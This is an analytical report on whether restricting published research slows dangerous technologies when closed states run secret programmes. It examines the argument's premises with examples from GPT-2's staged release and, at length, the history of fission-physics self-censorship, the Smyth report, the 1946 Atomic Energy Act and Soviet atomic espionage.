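# Does restricting published research slow a dangerous technology when closed states work in secret?

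## The argument and its premises

A publication restriction is any limit on releasing research to the public, which includes foreign governments. Most science works by open publication, meaning that researchers release their methods and results so that others can check and build on them. Pressure for restrictions usually comes when results could help someone make a weapon. The early disputes were about cryptography and nuclear physics, and more recent ones have been about biology and artificial intelligence (AI).

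Restrictions vary in strength. Under self-censorship, authors or journals withhold results without being legally required to. According to Shea (2004), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for the US Congress, physicists working on nuclear fission did this before the United States entered the Second World War because they feared helping a German bomb project. Under prepublication review, the research funder reads a paper before it goes to a journal and can ask for changes. Export controls forbid anyone to pass listed technologies, or technical information about them, to foreigners without a licence. Classification is the strongest tool because it gives a government legal control over who may see the information. Shea writes that American policy in 2004 left "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted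 unless the government classified it.

Opponents of a restriction often say it will not work because someone less scrupulous will do the research anyway. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better course. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes plausible text, because it feared mass-produced fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own copy, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). The students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which they thought made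 partial publication futile.

In arguments about weapons, the less scrupulous party is usually a closed state, meaning one whose government can run large research programmes without telling its public, press or courts.

1. (Compliance) A publication restriction binds only those who comply with it.
2. (Defection) Closed states do not comply.
3. (Independence) The secret programmes of closed states advance regardless of what others publish.
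4. (Conclusion) So a publication restriction slows only the compliant.

In this report, a secret programme is organised research whose existence or results outsiders cannot see. Open societies also run secret programmes, such as the one that built the first atomic bomb.

### Why everything hangs on Independence

The premise about compliance is close to a truism. Shea points out that without agreement among scientists abroad, foreign laboratories would keep publishing sensitive results, and foreign journals could lawfully print what American journals rejected. Even within the US, a review tied to federal funding would have missed more than half of both basic and applied research, since by Shea's figures the federal government funded 49% of the former and 26% of the latter. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) describe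 the working scientist's worry that a researcher who obeys the rules may be "scooped" by a competitor in a country with laxer ones.

Defection is probably true as well, but it matters less than it seems to. A state that secretly ignores a ban on research defeats the ban, at least in its own laboratories. A publication limit only means that people keep results to themselves, which a secret programme does already. If the limit affects a closed state at all, it does so by taking away papers that the state's scientists would have read, and they lose those papers whether or not their government has agreed to anything.

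The conclusion can therefore be false even if Compliance and Defection are both true, because a programme that relies on foreign papers slows down when the papers stop. Progress that one programme makes by using another's results is a spillover. Independence amounts to the claim that there is little or no spillover from open science to secret programmes.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging that claim by "counterfactual possession", which means whether the other side would have got the knowledge without the publication. It might make the discovery itself, learn of it from a friendly party, or read the same result in someone else's paper a few months later. Researchers often cite that last possibility as a reason to publish, but Shevlane and Dafoe think it should not count. If every laboratory reasons that another will publish soon, all of them publish, so each should ask what decision it would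 want the whole field to adopt.

Whether a secret programme already has the knowledge in a publication depends on the kind of knowledge. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a study of whether AI developers should release their models, gives the example of software flaws, which attackers probably know of already because they are easy to find. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the opposite extreme, which they call the "Einstein case", where only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge. Even a very able programme gains from reading research of that kind.

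People who can read a paper can't always use it. Some papers contain everything a reader needs to do harm, while others are useless without heavy investment and much more know-how. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, notes that copying an idea takes time and effort even when nobody guards it, and that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to keep up with what others find. The readers who gain most from publication are those skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to have found it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

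Whether a closed state is in that zone is an empirical question. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about state disinformation campaigns, concede that states may be the hardest actors to affect. They also suspect that many groups could rebuild an AI model from a paper, but that very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's original idea.

Taken literally, Independence is hard to believe of any programme that can read published research. A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that secret programmes lose less from a restriction than compliant ones do, which would still be enough to damage the case for restriction. But that claim has to be shown for particular programmes, using evidence of what they read and what they could do without it.

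### Three things "slow" can mean

The word "slow" in the conclusion hides a choice of aims.

Someone may want to delay the technology's first arrival anywhere in the world, to leave more time for defences, treaties or safety work. For that aim, only the fastest programme matters. If the open community is ahead, a restriction that slows only those who comply still delays first arrival, as long as the rival does not overtake the open community. A person with this aim could accept the whole argument, including its conclusion, and still support the restriction.

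The aim may instead be to delay a particular rival. The relevant measure is then the lag between one country reaching a capability and another reaching it, which a restriction can lengthen or shorten depending on which side it hurts more. Bostrom considers the effect on the lag more important in AI than the effect on the overall speed of development. He expects marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest influence on speed, but to make the race closer, since developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. A close race removes the option of pausing. In his example, a developer needs six extra months to build and test a way of controlling a very powerful system. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but otherwise the delay may let someone less careful get ahead.

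The remaining aim is to keep the technology away from small groups such as terrorists or criminals. The argument about closed states hardly applies to this aim, unless a closed state passes the knowledge on. Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a restriction only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoer, because many others have less talent and equipment.

A policy can meet one of these aims and fail another. Suppose an AI laboratory publishes a paper but withholds the code. A capable state can reconstruct the code from the paper with little loss, but a weak group may not be able to. Withholding the trained model mostly hinders people who cannot afford the computing power to train their own. To slow a strong rival, the laboratory would have to withhold the scientific insight, which is also what other scientists most want to read.

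A restriction that only partly works may still be worthwhile. Evans and colleagues argue that feasibility comes in degrees, and that how well a restriction must work depends on how much harm doing nothing would cause. For a discovery that could kill billions of people, they would accept censorship that contained the information imperfectly.

### How a restriction reaches a rival

The most obvious effect of restricting publication is to keep usable results from rivals. This applies only to future results, since papers already in foreign libraries stay there, and it helps most when a rival would struggle to work out the missing step.

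When papers on a subject stop appearing, readers may infer that the subject matters. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did so in 1942, when he noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. Readers can notice such a gap only if papers on the subject had appeared before, so withholding research from the start leaves no gap to notice. Announcing a restriction makes the subject's importance even easier to infer, and OpenAI told the press about its decision to restrict GPT-2.

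A rival that has picked up this signal may then work harder, because alarm can bring its scientists money, staff and political backing they could not get before. The reasoning behind the argument also encourages the country imposing the restrictions to work harder. According to a passage from Ed Regis's book *Nano* that Anissimov quotes, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, held that if the technology was coming anyway, a free democracy had to develop it first. Edward Teller drew a similar lesson about the hydrogen bomb. If both governments think like this, restrictions meant to slow the technology can lead both to spend more on it.

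Restrictions also hinder the restricting country's own researchers. Shea reports warnings that scientists would leave contentious fields and that collaboration would suffer. A 1984 article in *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), noted that more than a third of American Nobel laureates were naturalised citizens, many of them attracted partly by the freedom to publish. In a more concrete case, Australian researchers accidentally made a strain of mousepox that could infect even vaccinated mice, and the published result drew criticism for its weapons potential. *Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), credits the publication with setting scientists around the world to work. In November 2003 St. Louis University announced an effective medical defence against a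 similar and deadlier virus. The essay is a little too certain that publication sped things up, since nobody can know what would have happened without the paper, but the mechanism is plausible. The essay also grants that the case for secrecy is stronger for nuclear weapons, where the science had few other uses.

It is uncertain how much secrecy slows research. Evans and colleagues think the record shows that classified science can be very productive, though they also cite the criticism that nuclear classification held back civilian nuclear power. Bostrom argues that a firm that can keep its ideas to itself expects to earn more from them and may spend more on research, so a general rule in favour of openness could speed progress or slow it.

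Espionage complicates this because stolen material can replace published papers. Evans and colleagues mention insiders and cyberattacks as risks that remain even when research is classified. Stolen material can be better than a journal article, since it may include drawings, measurements and failed attempts that no journal would have published. But the supply is easier to interrupt, and a government afraid of exposing its source may let only a few of its scientists see the material. Where spies make up for the missing papers, the secret programme advances much as expected under Independence, although it still depends on other people's results.

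### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They show how the effects combine and are no estimate of any real programme.

A technology needs 100 units of progress. The open community makes 12 units a year when it publishes and 9 when it restricts publication, because its members see less of each other's work. A closed programme makes 6 units a year by itself and another 4 by reading what the open community publishes.

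| Case | Open community | Closed programme | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | 12 a year: 8.3 years | 10 a year: 10 years | Open community, by 1.7 years |
| Restriction alone | 9 a year: 11.1 years | 6 a year: 16.7 years | Open community, by 5.6 years |
| Restriction, and alarm raises the closed programme's own work to 9 | 9 a year: 11.1 years | 9 a year: 11.1 years | Tie |
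| Restriction, and spies replace the lost 4 units | 9 a year: 11.1 years | 10 a year: 10 years | Closed programme, by 1.1 years |

Restriction alone delays the technology by 2.8 years and more than triples the open community's lead, as its supporters hope. Alarm removes the lead but not the delay. With spies, the world's first arrival comes at 10 years, compared with 8.3 under open publication, and it happens in the closed state. Someone who only wanted time would count that as a modest success, but someone who feared the closed state would count it as a disaster. The result would be the same if Independence were true and the programme had made all 10 units unaided from the start.

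The restriction can backfire even if the closed programme recovers only part of what it lost. If the programme recovers about 1.8 of the 4 missing units, by any mix of effort and theft, the restriction has not lengthened the open community's lead. If it recovers 3, the lead is gone. The technology would first arrive sooner than under open publication only if the closed programme's total exceeded 12 units a year.

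Assuming steady rates somewhat overstates how much a closed programme gains from spying. A programme that has pulled ahead finds less worth stealing, so the table's last row is realistic only if the two sides are solving different parts of the problem and the closed programme can still take from the open community work it has not yet done itself.

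## Fission physicists censor themselves, 1939 to 1943

At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Germany, found that a neutron can break a uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, in a chain reaction. Slow neutrons are especially likely to split uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were ordinary water, heavy water (which contains a heavier form of hydrogen) and carbon in the form of graphite.

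At first nobody knew whether fission released neutrons, or how many. In the spring of 1939 a few physicists tried and failed to keep the answer from Germany. They tried again a year later, with more success.

### The pact of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' letters and interviews. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the form he then had in mind, and they disliked secrecy in science.

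News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should be kept secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi called the possibility remote and, when pressed, put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if they might die of it.

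On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was the most likely to find the neutrons first. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed to hold back results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the idea had been dropped, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

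Two teams at Columbia had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, who would argue for openness after the war, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would abide by the majority, and the journal held the papers.

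After the physicists heard about the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. He also thought that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because Columbia could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read Columbia's. Szilard was proposing to use against an ally the same advantage that a closed state has over an open one.

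On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled Halban proposing that physicists keep sending papers to journals to establish the date of each discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Support came quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help in Britain, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along with the attempt, which left only the French still to agree.

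Joliot and his colleagues declined around 5 April, and when Szilard asked again, Joliot cabled, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now". Weart reconstructs several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected somebody to break an unprecedented pact, especially since, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were promoting it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets. And the secret seemed to be leaking anyway, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already announced the French result.

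George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then let the American papers go to print. Weart says Pegram thought secrecy was hopeless without French cooperation. Szilard remembered another reason, which was that Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they were common knowledge. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber about the results, after making him promise to keep quiet.

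This first attempt failed because physicists in a democracy would not join, partly for fear that other physicists in democracies would scoop them. The closed states played no part in the failure. This is a problem for Compliance, because the open community has to agree to a restriction before it can bind anyone.

### What the French paper set off

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two was more accurate but had made a chain reaction look barely possible, and the French estimate made one look more likely.

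*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes Germany's response. Within days Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk in Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. Separately, on 24 April, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office to suggest using fission to make an explosive. The education ministry's experts met on 29 April and decided to obtain all the uranium stocks in Germany, and their chairman banned the export of uranium compounds. By the outbreak of war in September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to fission.

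The same paper alarmed the British physicist George Thomson. By 26 April a British minister had asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. In the Soviet Union the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could be built that would destroy a city. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. He is less sure of this link than of the British and German cases.

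So Independence did not hold for Germany in April 1939. The founders of its official programme started it within a week of a foreign publication, and in response to it.

French silence might have delayed Germany by some months, but it is hard to see it causing a delay of years, because able German scientists were already working on fission. Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success" and that his failure was a disaster. Badash and colleagues think nobody could have suppressed the discovery, since scientists often make the same discovery independently when the time is ripe. Weart has a good point about the experiment itself, which took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and which only Paris and Columbia were then attempting. But German scientists had discovered fission, and an American magazine had connected it with explosives by February. In June, two months after scientists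 in the democracies had failed to agree on silence, the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published a review of fission research in an open journal, predicting an exceedingly violent explosion in a large enough mass of uranium.

Publication also helped Germany's enemies. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, wrote a paper on critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. He hesitated to publish it because he did not want to draw attention to the subject, but went ahead after convincing himself that a bomb would need large amounts of separated uranium-235, which seemed impossible to obtain. In the spring of 1940 he and Otto Frisch used the same theory to show that a few kilograms would be enough, and their result saved a British project that was close to being abandoned.

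Soviet physicists were also reading Peierls. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton based their own calculation on Peierls's paper and stressed how important it had been to them. In 1941 they calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms, but the German invasion that June prevented the result from being published.

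### Breit's committee and the withheld papers

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly carried on. Like Flerov, they noticed a gap in a rival's journals, because German papers had become scarce. By April 1940 they had also heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was reserved for uranium research.

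In February 1940 Szilard tried again, starting with his own work. He sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor to delay printing it. The US government had set up a committee on uranium the previous autumn, but it had done almost nothing since. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned the White House that the paper would appear unless the government took an interest. The committee met in April. The only response Szilard got on secrecy was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists might censor themselves.

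Over the next few months several discoveries came up for decision:

- In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's circle, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. It was already in proof.
- That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found the number very small, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time, and Fermi kept the value secret.
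- In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner argued that in a reactor it would turn into a new element that should itself undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Weart calls Turner's paper a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to wait.

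One paper escaped the self-censorship when the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on 15 June. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made neptunium, the first step on the path that Turner had predicted. They had not seen the connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already working on a remedy. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, and proposed there that scientists censor their own journals. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June, but Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, dates it to April. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. He wrote to journal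 editors asking them to send him any doubtful paper on fission. He mailed copies to the other members of his subcommittee, who included Pegram and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print the paper. Papers that the subcommittee held back still went to a limited number of researchers.

No law required anyone to take part, and Smyth reports complete cooperation. Within a year or two the committee had almost no papers left to review, because most American physicists had moved into war work.

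Breit's procedure for withholding papers succeeded where the 1939 pact had failed partly because both opinion and incentives had changed. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The German army was overrunning France when he wrote. The Americans' chief competitors, in Paris, had already stopped publishing, so an author who waited was much less likely to lose credit for a discovery. Breit also promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. To address the same concern about credit, Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name.

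The physicists who withheld their plutonium papers eventually got credit for them. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had submitted their evidence for element 94, later called plutonium, in January 1941, and a second paper confirmed it in March. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) quotes the letters in which Tate and two other physicists discussed what to do with 18 withheld papers after the war. Tate was advised that he had no legal duty to consult anyone but that it would be prudent to ask the army's declassification office. He noted that the government's published account already indicated what the letters to the editor among the 18 contained. Many of the 18, including both plutonium papers, appeared in April 1946. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) carries a printed note that it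 was voluntarily withheld until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

The committee could not take back the neptunium letter, and a reader who knew about fission might have worked out the rest. Smyth records that Cockcroft was recommending research on plutonium by December 1940, but Britain and America had begun to exchange information by then, so he may not have relied on the printed letter alone. The committee did keep foreign readers from seeing Turner's argument and Seaborg's proof that plutonium existed.

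### The carbon value and the German reactor

Weart's boldest claim is that publishing Fermi's value for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the Second World War. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, turned to heavy water, and never got enough of it.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen of Heidelberg made the German measurement in January 1941, using a sphere of graphite bricks made by Siemens. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in different countries, gives the familiar account that Bothe ruled graphite out because he found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through it, when the correct figure was about 50. Historians have speculated that boron and cadmium in his sample were absorbing the neutrons.

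Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and came to a different view. Physicists measure absorption as a cross section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, and for carbon they use thousandths of a unit called the barn. Bothe calculated it from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

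Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ is the scattering cross section (how readily carbon deflects neutrons) and L is the distance Bothe measured. He got a σₐ of 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. After burning a sample and testing the ash for impurities, he estimated 7.5 for pure carbon. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor would work only if σₐ was no higher than 7.8.

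Bothe made two errors. He used a value for carbon's scattering cross-section (σₛ) that was about a fifth too low, which made the absorption look too high. Fermi used the same value, which came from a 1935 Columbia experiment. Bothe also judged the graphite's purity by its ash. Boron absorbs neutrons strongly, and some of it escapes as gas when graphite burns, so the ash contained less boron than the graphite had. Fermi ran into the same puzzle in the same month, and an expert at his graphite supplier reasoned about it much as Bothe did.

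Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime figures with modern data:

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Standard American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, US, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Graphite for the first American reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 |

Even after correction, Siemens graphite is much worse than anything the Americans used. Bothe's conclusion was therefore correct for the graphite he had, though not for carbon in general.

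The most useful thing German physicists could have learned from a Columbia publication was that Bothe's sample was impure. They found this out themselves in April 1941, when Hanle reported about seven parts per million of boron in the Siemens graphite. German Army Ordnance acknowledged the boron in its February 1942 review of the whole project but still rejected carbon, because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce.

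For Germany that was probably true. Extra heating drives out most impurities but leaves the boron, so a manufacturer has to start with coke that contains very little of it. The Americans found such coke in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited Speer, a small Pennsylvania firm that used unusually clean petroleum coke from a nearby oil company. In May 1942 a test pile of Speer graphite came within half a per cent of sustaining a chain reaction. The government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production, and Fermi had a working reactor in December. Germany was short of coke even for steel. Siemens had made its best graphite from imported American petroleum coke, but those imports stopped in January 1940. Fermi did not measure carbon until that April, so even immediate publication would have come too late for Siemens to order more.

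Weart's view still has some support. Army Ordnance circulated reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. A paper in the *Physical Review* in the summer of 1940 could have reached Bothe before he ran his experiment, and the search for clean graphite might have begun while the army was still hopeful. But Park and colleagues argue that a reactor of Siemens graphite would have been impractically large, and that the method for removing boron with chlorine dates only from 1947. Secrecy probably delayed a clear understanding of carbon in Germany by some months, but it is unlikely to have prevented a German reactor.

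According to Weart, the secret may also have misled Germany's enemies. Joliot's collaborators were still committed to heavy water when they escaped to England in 1940, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Soviet physicists also did not take carbon seriously at first.

### Soviet physicists and the missing papers

Soviet scientists drew on foreign journals while those journals still published useful research. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, wrote to the defence commissar to urge a military uranium programme. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited recent research papers, "most of them published abroad", which showed that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235. He said the material would very likely make a powerful explosive and asked for a special laboratory. He and two colleagues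 had already proposed a way to enrich uranium, which raises its share of uranium-235.

Maslov took his premises from foreign papers, but he still had to convince his own side, and leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea. Kurchatov had reported on chain reactions to the Academy of Sciences in the autumn of 1940, and the academicians decided they knew too little to ask the government for substantial funding. The German invasion then sent most Soviet physicists to other war work.

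Georgy Flerov, who had discovered with a colleague that uranium sometimes splits by itself, kept pressing for the research to resume. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, describes the letter Flerov sent to Stalin in April 1942. Papers on fission had stopped appearing in American, British and German journals, and Flerov suspected secret work in all three countries. He asked Stalin to act and complained that the official responsible for science had ignored his earlier letters.

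It is doubtful that Flerov's letter changed anything, though his inference was correct and people often cite the story to show that secrecy defeats itself. By the time he wrote, Soviet intelligence had known about the British project for six months. A spy in London, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross, had passed on the report of the MAUD committee, which assessed the bomb for the British government. The report reached Moscow in October 1941 and contained details that Stalin could not have learned from a gap in the journals. Holloway summarises them: 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, the work would take two or three years, and there was a particular method of enriching the uranium.

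Even so, the Soviet government did nothing with the report for almost a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the British had planted the material. Stalin ordered work to begin on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence arrived about German research on a bomb.

Flerov's letter came five months before that order, so it may have contributed. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb and later became Kurchatov's assistant, said only that it may have played some role. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books also expresses uncertainty about whether the letter alone would have made a difference. It may have made the spies' reports easier to believe, since Flerov had reached a similar conclusion without seeing them, but this is speculation. Even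 if American journals had kept printing harmless papers about fission, Stalin would still have had the British report and the news about Germany, which are enough to explain his decision.

In the autumn of 1942 Kurchatov took charge of the project and saw the British material for the first time. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. The authorities did not let him share the material with his colleagues. He spent the rest of the year planning and recruiting, and in 1943 he started to design a reactor. Progress was slow because the project had very little uranium, no heavy water and few working accelerators. Spies would later supply the design of the American bomb, but Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the whole Soviet effort still employed no more than about 1,000 people.

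## Keeping the atomic bomb secret after 1945

In 1942 the US Army took over the American bomb project, which became known as the Manhattan Project, and military secrecy replaced the physicists' voluntary censorship. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, treated everything about it as secret. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that officials gave little thought to which facts needed protection until around the end of the war, when they began to consider releasing some. Officials first released a book, and a law followed a year later.

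### The Smyth report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth report, a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth.

People with opposite aims had wanted the Smyth Report published. Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), recalled that some of the project's leaders thought the public had to understand how much the bomb would change world politics. The officials responsible for secrecy also wanted a fairly full report, because too many people had worked on the bomb for total silence to be possible, and an official account would set a limit on what anyone else could say. In the foreword, Groves warned that people who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He also asked for more names in the text because, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein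 in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), he feared that scientists who felt denied credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

Groves left the basic nuclear physics in the published account. He cut the metallurgy, much of the chemistry, and the design work done at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bombs. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, got two paragraphs, though it had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves cut the metallurgy because he thought an average scientist could not get the necessary materials and would find such work extremely difficult without them. His reasoning is close to the test of counterfactual possession, since he was withholding what readers could not find out for themselves.

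Some critics at the time thought Groves was guarding the wrong information. Groves expected the newspapers to report which methods of making bomb material had worked, so he let Smyth disclose them. The critics argued that a rival needed the broad outline to start and would work out the details along the way.

The Soviet Union soon published a careful Russian translation. The American army's first printing had mentioned that an unforeseen effect, in which fission products absorb neutrons and choke the reaction, very nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Princeton University Press edition of September 1945 left that sentence out. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the editions and noticed that the Russian translation mostly followed the Princeton text but included the omitted sentence. He concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had gone through the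 book in great detail and that the information was no longer secret. The cut may have drawn attention to the sentence, much as the missing fission papers had alerted Flerov, though translators with both editions might just have used the fuller one.

Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how far other countries had relied on his report or on spies. He guessed that both mattered little compared with the basic principles, which physicists everywhere knew by 1940, and the certainty, after Hiroshima, that a bomb would work. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but his report did leave out the cause of the Hanford trouble and the nature of the barriers used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

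The Smyth report's one advantage over stolen documents was that anyone could read it. Kurchatov could show the intelligence to very few colleagues, while a Soviet chemist or engineer could keep a copy of the report. It probably did more to orient them than to inform Kurchatov, who must already have known much of what was in it.

### Secret from birth

In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. An early version of the bill had a section headed "Dissemination of Information", which called for releasing technical information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. By the time the bill reached President Truman on 1 August, Congress had replaced that section with one headed "Control of Information".

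In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, or using that material to generate power, except data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. People call this data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is restricted from the moment it exists until an official releases it, whereas other information is open until an official restricts it. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, many take the definition to cover work in which no government agency had any part. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would possess restricted data.

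Someone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, while someone who only had reason to believe the data would help a foreign nation could get ten years. Congress also barred any exchange with other countries about industrial uses until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The ban shut out Britain, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

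Congress controlled materials as well as information. The Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country, and exporting uranium ore required its licence. The category of restricted data still exists, and the current U.S. Code provides for returning weapon-design information to that category after it has been removed.

The law came too late to protect the design of the first plutonium bomb, because Moscow had received a description of it about a year before Truman signed the law.

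### What the spies supplied

The description came from Los Alamos. A laboratory article, *Oscar Seborer*, names Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass as wartime spies there. Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spy there, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015).

Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had taken refuge in Britain, was the most valuable of the three. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway says that Fuchs provided a detailed description of the bomb and information about how plutonium behaves, including a serious difficulty that Soviet physicists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, also reported on the plutonium bomb, which gave Moscow a second account to check against Fuchs's.

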